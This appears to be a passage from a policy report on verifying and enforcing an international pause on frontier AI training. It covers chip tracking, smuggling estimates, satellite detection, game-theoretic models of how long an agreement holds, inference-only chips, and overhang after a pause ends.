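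Computing power is common, but few organisations could buy 100,000 specialised chips, at about $30,000 each, without somebody noticing. Villasenor's comparison with uranium therefore no longer works well for frontier training. His point about lawful uses is more convincing, because inspectors who find a building full of AI chips still have to work out what the chips are being used for.

### The size of a secret run

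How easily a run can be hidden depends on how big it is, and that can be estimated. The calculation here is this text's own. Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Suppose it uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second during training, or roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes

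**5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 14.5 million chip-days**

A training run of this size would take 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. The chips alone would cost more than $4 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so this run would draw just under 200 megawatts.

A developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer. About 40,000 chips, drawing some 50 megawatts, would finish the same run in a year. With 10,000 chips the run would take four years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end.

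Proposed ceilings on training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand, and a lower ceiling means inspectors have to look for smaller violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name a ceiling, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table applies the same arithmetic to a range of sizes. Its last column uses the paper's finding that satellite images reliably reveal sites with roughly 10,000 or more H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them.

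| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Power | Would satellite images reveal an unconcealed site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | Unlikely |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 38 MW | Probably |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 190 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 380 MW | Almost certainly |

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different rows of the table in mind. If the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, Villasenor is right that inspectors could easily miss a violation. But a developer who trains slightly above that ceiling isn't advancing the frontier, since DeepSeek's R1 already took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Secret training could keep a moratorium from slowing AI only if developers hid runs as large as those at the bottom of the table, at least for now. Better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so dangerous runs will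 move up the table over time.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips and rely less on searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites, so a violator may not need a single large building. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors at fewer than 20 plants could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible at present, and in the worst case governments could halt chip production.

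Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, about seven times as many as the run above needs. Most presumably belong to ordinary firms whose chips nobody has counted yet, but records alone can't rule out that somebody has gathered a large number in one place. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is.

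#### What smuggling shows

The best evidence of how many chips can be moved in secret comes from China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions for most of that time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is four and a half times the computing power needed for the training run described above.

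Epoch AI estimated the total number of diverted chips in two ways. It added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for undetected cases. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The two results, about 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well. But the adjustment for undetected cases depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

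Other estimates are lower but of the same order of magnitude. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one and Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

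Customs records give some independent evidence that restricted chips reach China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct purchase by universities and research institutions.

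In the largest alleged case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, many of them newer than the H100, with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s. If they had all reached one buyer, they would have been almost exactly enough for the training run calculated above. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, but they seem to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

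A state can probably acquire enough chips in secret, but it is less clear whether it could gather them for one secret training run. Past smuggling is little evidence either way. Reporters found 70 to 100 dealers in China, many of whom sold a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time, and there is no public evidence that one buyer collected 100,000. The dealers could also advertise, because selling restricted chips is legal in China, but Chinese police would be looking for them if China had joined a moratorium.

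The enforcement record is still discouraging. Authorities often learned about shipments long after the chips had gone, and the indictment that made the allegations public came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company. A training run lasts a few months, so inspectors who discover one a year later can punish the developer only after it has the model.

### Looking for the buildings

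Inspectors can use satellites without the inspected country's cooperation. In the images, analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but produces about 10 megawatts of heat, so it usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant. Such equipment is rare on small buildings, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with no distinctive appearance.

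The threshold of 10,000 chips is based on one open study by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may do better than an outside researcher using public images.

Epoch AI's search of images, permits and company documents located facilities housing 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, but it covered only the largest sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, and that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends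 satellite images, alongside other tools, as an independent check on permits and company statements.

Inspectors could use electricity records to decide where to look for secret training, but they would then have to visit the sites to confirm it. A utility notices a customer that draws 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also do this. In one count, the United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign state's utility might not give.

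A state that hid a data centre underground would still have to power it. The generators in Cheyenne Mountain, the American military's bunker in Colorado, could probably run about 10,000 of the most advanced chips, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. Running them continuously would take about one tanker of diesel a day, so the run above would need about 15 tankers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden and tightly guarded would be hard to find through inspections, supplier records, satellite images or public sources.

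Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They consider this range very uncertain because there is little research on active concealment.

A state could also spread a training run across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical, and point out that a government willing to break a treaty is unlikely to be deterred by a run that costs 30 percent more. If they are right, searching for large buildings will become less and less effective, and detection will depend on having counted the chips.

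### Telling training from inference

A moratorium on training would let developers go on serving customers, so a developer might train in a publicly known data centre and report the work as inference. Inspectors can count the chips there and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any, but it is harder to find out what the chips are computing.

One way to detect secret training is for the operator to keep a log of every job. Inspectors pick some of the jobs, repeat them on other machines and compare the results. If they can confirm enough jobs, the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run. But to repeat a job, the inspectors need the developer's code and the model's weights, which may be among the most sensitive secrets a country has. They would have to repeat the jobs in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, and none exists.

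Measuring the chips from outside is less intrusive, and could help distinguish training from inference because the two differ in how much power they draw and how much data the chips exchange. Scher and Thiergart think a state could defeat most such measurements, for example by training somewhat more slowly in a way that resembles inference. The measurements would be more reliable if inspectors read the code once, recorded what approved inference looks like on those machines, and then checked only for departures from that pattern.

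Limits on communication seem more promising. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer's question on its own. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips that communicate quickly with each other but very slowly with the rest. The slow connections could carry text but not the updates for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment could do this with minor changes and without anyone reading code. These limits would hinder lawful work on images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around them.

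Reinforcement learning weakens all of these checks. Much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks, which is inference, so it looks like any other inference. Scher and Thiergart designed their checks mainly for pretraining, and laboratories now spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

Better hardware may eventually make secret training harder. Engineers could put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would report or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimate that devices inspectors add to existing chips would take one to three years to prepare, and that new chips with the security built in would take two to five. Chips that could run models but not train them would make secret training easier to prevent, but nobody has built one that would withstand a capable state's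 attempts to bypass the restriction.

If inspectors can't verify what a data centre is doing, they can require its owner to switch it off, and a shutdown is easy to check. The checks described here are needed only because governments would like to keep existing AI services running.

### People who know

Many people could expose a secret frontier project, because engineers, construction crews, chip suppliers and managers would each know part of it, though Villasenor treats whistleblowers as the exception. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reviews 28 verification methods and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects.

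Governments could encourage people to report secret training. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they may interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and check where well-known specialists now work. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, which is few enough to track.

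The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. A strong legal power to inspect may therefore do little if governments don't want a public quarrel.

Whistleblowers will also matter less as AI takes over more of the research. If a few loyal people can supervise thousands of AI agents, fewer people could talk. Scher thinks that once models can do AI research by themselves, a secret project will need only chips.

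### What inspectors could use now

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates each method by how ready the technology is. It identifies no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, spying or protecting whistleblowers. It gives its lowest rating to devices built into the chips for tracking and monitoring. The table combines these ratings with the judgements described above.

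| Method | Ready? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Yes | Chips sold before tracking began, smuggled chips |
| Satellite images | Yes | Sites under about 10 MW, the use of a known site |
| Electricity records | Yes, if utilities cooperate | Sites that generate their own power or resemble industry |
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Yes, with access | Sites that nobody has declared or found |
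| Repeating declared jobs | No, it needs a trusted data centre | Undeclared chips |
| Limits on communication between chips | Nearly | Reinforcement learning, future training methods |
| Secure hardware in or beside chips | No, one to five years away | Older chips without it |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Yes | Small, loyal or highly automated projects |

A method of detecting secret training can be technically ready without anyone having set it up. No government, for example, has a complete register of AI chips, and building one would mean locating millions that are already in use.

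Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, with strong political support and some cooperation from the inspected country. They also say that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of further work, but argue that physical access can substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre and count its chips don't need chips that report their own location.

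Scher's later paper is more cautious, because it covers restrictions on research as well as training. Scher is unsure how easy verification would be and names secret data centres as the hardest problem. One study he cites found that about half of the new methods in two leading models took no more than eight H100s to develop, too few for any known method to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

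Scher, Thiergart, Barnett and Abecassis have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. This gives them an interest in showing that verification can work, so their doubts about it are more persuasive than their optimism.

### Who is hiding from whom

A laboratory that deceives its own government is in a much weaker position than a government that deceives another government, but this distinction is missing from most arguments about secret training.

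#### A company hiding from its own government

Detection looks easiest in this case, which is the one Villasenor had in mind. A government can demand a company's electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud contracts, question its employees under oath and search its offices. Villasenor is probably right that officials couldn't check every company and university in the country, but to find frontier runs they would only need to check the handful of companies with 100,000 chips, and Nvidia and the cloud providers know which ones those are.

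The most likely violation is a company running forbidden training in its own declared data centres, perhaps by interpreting the rules loosely. The company would have to trust everyone who worked on the training to keep it secret, and auditors stationed inside the laboratory would make that harder. Scher describes the established laboratories as generally law-abiding, though they have not yet faced a long and expensive ban. Even under such a ban, the risk of prison would discourage individual managers, who would gain much less from a secret run than their company would.

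#### A state hiding its own project

A state that wants to train in secret can use military sites, order its utilities and police to keep quiet, and punish informants. Foreign inspectors would depend on satellites, spies, defectors and whatever access the treaty gave them. Scher and Thiergart assume that such a state might spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors, and they want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would.

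A state would need to divert only a small share of its compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including what it rents abroad. The run above would take about 5 percent of that. The United States has far more chips and would need to hide an even smaller share. A state that expected a moratorium could put chips aside before the count began, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten regard the first declaration as the point where hidden capacity matters most. If inspectors track new chips reliably after that, the hidden stock can't grow.

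States have a reason not to train in secret, because a rival that discovered the project would probably restart its own. That threat deters only states that think discovery is likely.

#### A state outside the agreement

A country that never signed a moratorium agreement wouldn't have to hide its training, so better verification wouldn't stop it. Its ability to train frontier models would depend on its access to chips, and the smuggling figures are most relevant here. They show that large numbers of chips get past export controls, though China would presumably have bought more without the controls.

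*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The paper estimates that if both countries stopped but did nothing about everyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects. In member countries, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. This limit is far stricter than is needed to catch frontier runs today, and it would affect any university department with a modest cluster.

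### What secrecy costs

A secret project would be slower than an open one even if nobody caught it. Chips on the Chinese grey market have sometimes cost one and a half to two times the normal price, and splitting a training run across several sites makes it more expensive. Above all, a secret project has to use far fewer chips, because larger projects are more likely to be discovered.

Figures from earlier sections allow a very rough estimate of the effect on c, which is this report's own. According to Epoch AI, the American laboratory xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose a laboratory of that size has to stop training publicly but continues in secret with 100,000 chips. According to the surveys of AI researchers, a cut of that size reduces research effort to a little under half. If the laboratory's methods improve at that reduced rate, and it can't add chips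 without attracting attention, it progresses at about 20 percent of its normal pace. With 10,000 hidden chips, it progresses at less than 10 percent.

The first figure is close to the 17 percent that the modified AI Futures Model gives for a developer that loses nine tenths of its compute. Good AI assistants could raise both figures, and a shortage of willing staff could lower them. A state that had hidden as many chips as a whole laboratory normally uses would do much better, but if it couldn't add more, it would be in the same position as a developer under a fixed ceiling on training runs, whose c is about 0.45. To cheat and lose nothing, a leader would have to hide a full-sized laboratory and keep expanding it at the usual rate, and there is no evidence that anyone could do that under a moratorium with serious inspections. With self-reporting alone, as Villasenor expected, a company could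 come much closer by continuing to train in its own data centres.

Staff would be harder to find. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing they would be caught. It also covers the whole field, so a government that protected its own researchers from prosecution could keep a larger share of them. Those researchers would still be unable to publish or recruit openly, and they would have fewer colleagues to find their mistakes, the disadvantage of secret development that Raymond himself described.

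A company also couldn't openly sell a model it had no permission to train, and a sudden unexplained improvement in its products would give inspectors a reason to investigate. It would have to use other revenue to pay for a training run on billions of dollars' worth of chips, and could benefit only by using the model internally or waiting for the moratorium to end. A government can bear that cost more easily, since it may want the model for its army or intelligence services and doesn't need to sell it.

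## How long a pause can hold and whether the lost time is made up

A moratorium gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Chips accumulate and methods improve, so each year a violator can train the same model with a smaller project. When the moratorium ends, developers may also recover some of the lost time by using the chips and ideas they saved. The size of both effects depends mostly on whether the rules let chip production and research continue.

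### A smaller project to hide

The secret training run in the previous section used 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days. If methods improve threefold a year, a little slower than the central estimate used earlier, a violator could get the same result with about 48,000 chips after one year, 16,000 after two and 600 after five. Six hundred chips draw less than one megawatt. Satellite images become unreliable below about 10,000 chips, and the run would shrink to that size after two years and five months.

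The world's stock of chips grows too. If it doubled every six months, the share a violator had to divert would fall twelvefold a year. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that accompanies Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training-run size below which no one can enforce the rules.

A pause can still delay AI development even after a secret project passes the frozen frontier. Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips from the start, and everybody else stays at today's level. A 100-day run on those chips would match the frozen frontier only after about two and a half years. After five years, such a run would be worth 17 times the compute of the frozen frontier's best run, a gain equal to about one year of normal progress. The frontier would then be four years behind where it would have been without the pause, instead of five.

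Governments that want to freeze capability also have to lower a FLOP ceiling over time. A ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁴ to rule out the same model five years later. Under a fixed ceiling, developers can legally train better models every year, which is why the pace kept, c, was about 0.45 in that case.

Restricting research on methods would slow all of this. The table shows how many chips the same run would need at different speeds of research.

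| Methods improve | After one year | After two years | After five years | Fewer than 10,000 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 14,500 | 1,450 | 1 or 2 | 14 months |
| Threefold a year | 48,000 | 16,000 | 600 | 29 months |
| At half that speed | 84,000 | 48,000 | 9,300 | Almost 5 years |
| At a tenth of that speed | 130,000 | 116,000 | 84,000 | 24 years |

The bottom row assumes enforcement near the optimistic end, since Scher guesses that a criminal ban would leave 1 to 10 percent of the research effort. The ban would also have to cover research done by AI. If a company can run thousands of AI researchers on the chips that serve its customers, a law that binds only human researchers won't slow progress in methods much. Barnett and colleagues include limits on inference among the powers that governments may need, partly to prevent uncontrolled automated research.

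As hidden runs get smaller, governments may also stop trusting the checks on chips they know about. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how they could then show each other everything their chips are running or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would end the income from inference and make restraint much more expensive.

### A clock that runs while both sides comply

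An agreement can weaken even if nobody cheats and methods don't improve. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, shows this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a model of two rival countries. Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when models match the top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause they would declare their chips, let inspectors count them, and train only in audited data centres.

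#### The model

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. Better models make research more productive, up to ten times as productive at the top of the scale. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles once a year.

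The follower advances by its own research and by learning from the leader:

**follower's speed = own research + δ × gap**

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning. This part shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research goes at a constant speed, it catches a leader who has stopped after

**ln(1 + u) / δ months**

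where u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops. A follower that owes four fifths of its progress to the leader needs about twice as long to catch up as its lag suggests. In Gan's main example the follower starts six months behind and catches up in twelve. In the terms of the delay formula, L is 6 and s averages 0.5. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose δ to fit them, so the model is no evidence that followers really depend on leaders this much.

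#### The time available

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again. The leader then has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan defines the response window as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts in the second year has more compute than one that starts on the first day. After two years of perfect compliance, catching up would take the follower less than six months.

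To find out when this becomes a problem, Gan gives each country invented payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, which costs each country 27m. If they find it in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. With a response window of w months, cheating doesn't pay as long as

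**m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w**

The 2.2 is what a country gains from a successful breakout compared with a race, and the 1.5 is what it gains from cooperating. Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 on monitoring, so m can't exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. In the example, the window falls below that in month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
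|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

#### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan says that no evidence guides the main payoffs, and the date moves a lot when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
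|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower owes 41 percent of its progress to the leader, down from 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower keeps pace by its own research alone | Never |
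| The rivals are equal, and a twelve-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement in the example lasts until too little of the 36-month pause is left for a breakout to succeed. Shared safety research also helps the agreement last, because it makes cooperation less dangerous and so gives each country more to lose by cheating.

The assumption about the follower seems to me the most doubtful. If a Chinese developer kept up its normal speed by copying existing American models, it would close a seven-month gap in about seven months, and with Gan's payoffs the agreement would fail within weeks. Other assumptions make the agreement look more fragile than it is. Gan counts being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the same simulation a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6.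 If reaching the top first is what matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

In the example, cheating is deterred only because the cheat would lose so much if caught. On the first day, the inspectors have just a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. By Gan's formula, a government that wanted a 90 percent chance would have to buy about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for.

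The threat to restart can also fail if a race is dangerous enough. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, two racing countries have an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent if both keep a 36-month pause. A leader who believed these figures would rather let the other side cheat than race against it, and the follower would know that. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the window would already be too short.

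The agreement in the example would stop being worthwhile less than a third of the way through Plan A's five years. Gan doesn't conclude that Plan A would fail, but its negotiators would have to keep the cost of monitoring below what each country gains from cooperating at every date until 2040. Of the terms that would help in the model, the most obvious is a limit on new chips, because the agreement stops moving toward the point where it isn't worthwhile if compute doesn't grow.

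An agreement that collapsed in month 19 would still have held the frontier back for more than a year and a half.

### Why a later pause leaves less time

The level at which countries pause also affects how quickly a violator can do something dangerous. Someone who breaks a pause at a high level has better AI research assistants and less progress left to make. By Gan's figures, a violator with the leader's resources would need 18 months at full speed to get from the bottom of the scale to the top, but only about three months from the middle, partly because it would also start with more chips.

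Plan A would pause near the top of Gan's scale, whereas the countries in Gan's example pause at the bottom. The model doesn't extend past the top, but if research kept speeding up beyond that point, a breach of Plan A's pause would leave inspectors even less time than in the example.

Waiting to start a pause makes it harder to enforce, even if more capable models help with safety research, because a violator would start closer to a dangerous system. If a violator could build one in three months, inspectors who need a year to discover the violation and agree on a response would be too late. Governments could set the limit lower to give themselves more time, and could even order companies to delete the weights of their newest models. But they couldn't delete open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a violator could still start from those.

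### Chips that can't train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would target the growth of compute directly. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As production of the new chips grew, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

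An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires but inference doesn't. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the authors, told Nautilus that the chips could also block any model that hadn't passed safety tests. A more extreme design fixes one model permanently in the silicon. The newsletter article *Hardwired* describes such a chip, the HC1 from the Toronto company Taalas, which runs a small Llama model. Taalas claims it is 74 times as fast as one of Nvidia's chips, though nobody outside the company has published a test. Companies have had little reason to buy chips like this because frontier models go out of date so quickly, but a pause would remove that problem.

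#### How long it could last

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, say that such a pause could continue for a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the run that takes 145,000 H100s today would take two or three after ten years, and a run 100 times larger would take about 250. Today's run would still need 10,000 chips after a decade only if efficiency improved by no more than about 30 percent a year. It would still need more than 16 H100s, the size at which a treaty would require registration according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), if efficiency improved less than about 2.5-fold a year.

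Methods would probably improve more slowly under a hardwired pause, because researchers would lose the means to run training experiments as the old chips disappeared. The proposal would allow some training-capable chips in internationally run "scientific preserves", where researchers would have to declare their work. Whether the pause lasted four years or ten might depend on how strictly the preserves limited efficiency research.

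#### Conditions and objections

The authors study only a pause that both the United States and China want, provided each can check on the other. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, perhaps to get China interested, but doesn't count on a solo pause lasting ten years. Governments would also need a nearly complete census of existing chips and strict monitoring of chip factories. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and another of the authors, expects tax records to help with the census, since a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will want to deduct the cost.

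A pause may be weakest at the beginning. Millions of chips that can be used for training already exist, producing replacements would take time, and Fithian says the tools for checking that the old chips aren't training are still in development. He is somewhat reassured by the size of the violation inspectors would have to detect, since he estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

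Reinforcement learning poses a technical problem because inference-only chips could produce the millions of practice attempts, leaving only the model updates to a much smaller set of training chips. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of the shift towards inference depend on whether laboratories use it to serve customers or as part of training. Chips that accept only approved models would block most of this training, because the updated model would no longer be the approved one. But even the HC1 has some memory for small add-ons that adjust its fixed model, so a developer could improve an approved model a little without changing the chip.

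In the English version of their article, published by Mint, the authors add that the owners of the approved models could become privileged monopolists and that Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to sustain the agreement. They also concede that cheating could get easier to hide as training becomes more efficient, but answer that the countries would be playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheated would lose the agreement's future benefits. Gan's model leaves out repeated renewals, which he agrees could make cooperation easier.

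### What happens when the limits end

Critics of a moratorium often say that developers would quickly make up the delay once the pause ended, because unused chips and methods would have accumulated.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the argument that AI development would make up the time lost to a pause. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Hardware improves during the ban, so developers can immediately train with far more compute than before. Capabilities then grow extremely fast, or even jump, until they are back on their old trend. This could be worse for safety than steady progress, since researchers and the public would have less time to get used to each new level.

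The argument that AI progress would speed up after a pause depends on two conditions, according to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. Governments must lift the limits suddenly, or developers must find a way round them, and developers must be able to get back to where they would have been. If progress resumes at its old speed, a six-month delay is never made up. Developers would probably recover some of the lost time but not all of it, because a laboratory can't skip a generation of models without losing what it would have learned from those training runs and the revenue and investment the models would have brought in.

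#### Delay that lasts and delay that doesn't

The earlier growth rates, 3.5-fold a year for methods and 4.5-fold for training compute, give a rough idea of how much lost progress developers could recover. At those rates, methods supply about 5.5 months of each year's progress and compute the other 6.5. When the pause ends, developers can use stockpiled chips immediately, but they still have to make the discoveries they missed. The table assumes a one-year halt to larger training runs.

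| What continues during the year | Delay when it ends | Developers could soon recover | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and chip purchases | 6.5 months | Up to 6.5 months | Little or none |
| Research only | 6.5 months | Little or none | 6.5 months |
| Chip purchases only | 12 months | Up to 6.5 months | At least 5.5 months |
| Neither | 12 months | Little or none | 12 months |

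"Soon" still means months, because a large run takes that long. The remaining delay could also shrink later, since extra chips speed up research too. But the usual proposal, a simple ban on large runs, is the one whose effect is easiest to undo. By contrast, a hardwired pause that worked would leave the world with fewer training chips than it had at the start, and development would probably restart more slowly than it had stopped.

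How late a milestone arrives also depends on when it was due. If a pause leaves the frontier six months behind and progress then runs at one and a half times its normal speed, the frontier takes a year to return to the old trend. A milestone originally due six months after the end of the pause would arrive two months late, and one due two years after it would arrive on time.

In Gan's model, a large overhang builds up during a 36-month pause. Compute grows 64-fold and research capacity eightfold, so the leader then covers in 3.6 months what would have taken 18. It reaches the top of the scale 21.6 months late, making up about 40 percent of the lost time. The most dangerous stretch of development also passes five times as fast. Gan still finds that a long mutual pause greatly reduces the risk, but this result depends on his assumptions that safety research continues throughout the pause and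 protects the later models, and that the first country to reach the top ends the danger from the other. Without the second assumption, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

#### Whether it has happened before

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for examples of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress. These would be cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a technology while an important input kept improving, and progress afterwards caught up with the trend. The group found no good example.

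Of the technologies held back by outside events, the land speed record came closest to a rapid return to its old trend. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a driver first broke the record in a car with a jet engine, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Optical cables did return rapidly to trend after a pause, but they had stalled for technical reasons. In the discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* on LessWrong, the growth of the American navy between the world wars came up as another partial case, but it didn't change the conclusion because other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

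AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Temporary rules tend to become permanent, or to give way to milder rules that still slow things down. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return, and reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI developers are among the main buyers of AI chips, so a ban would leave chipmakers with less reason to improve the chips.

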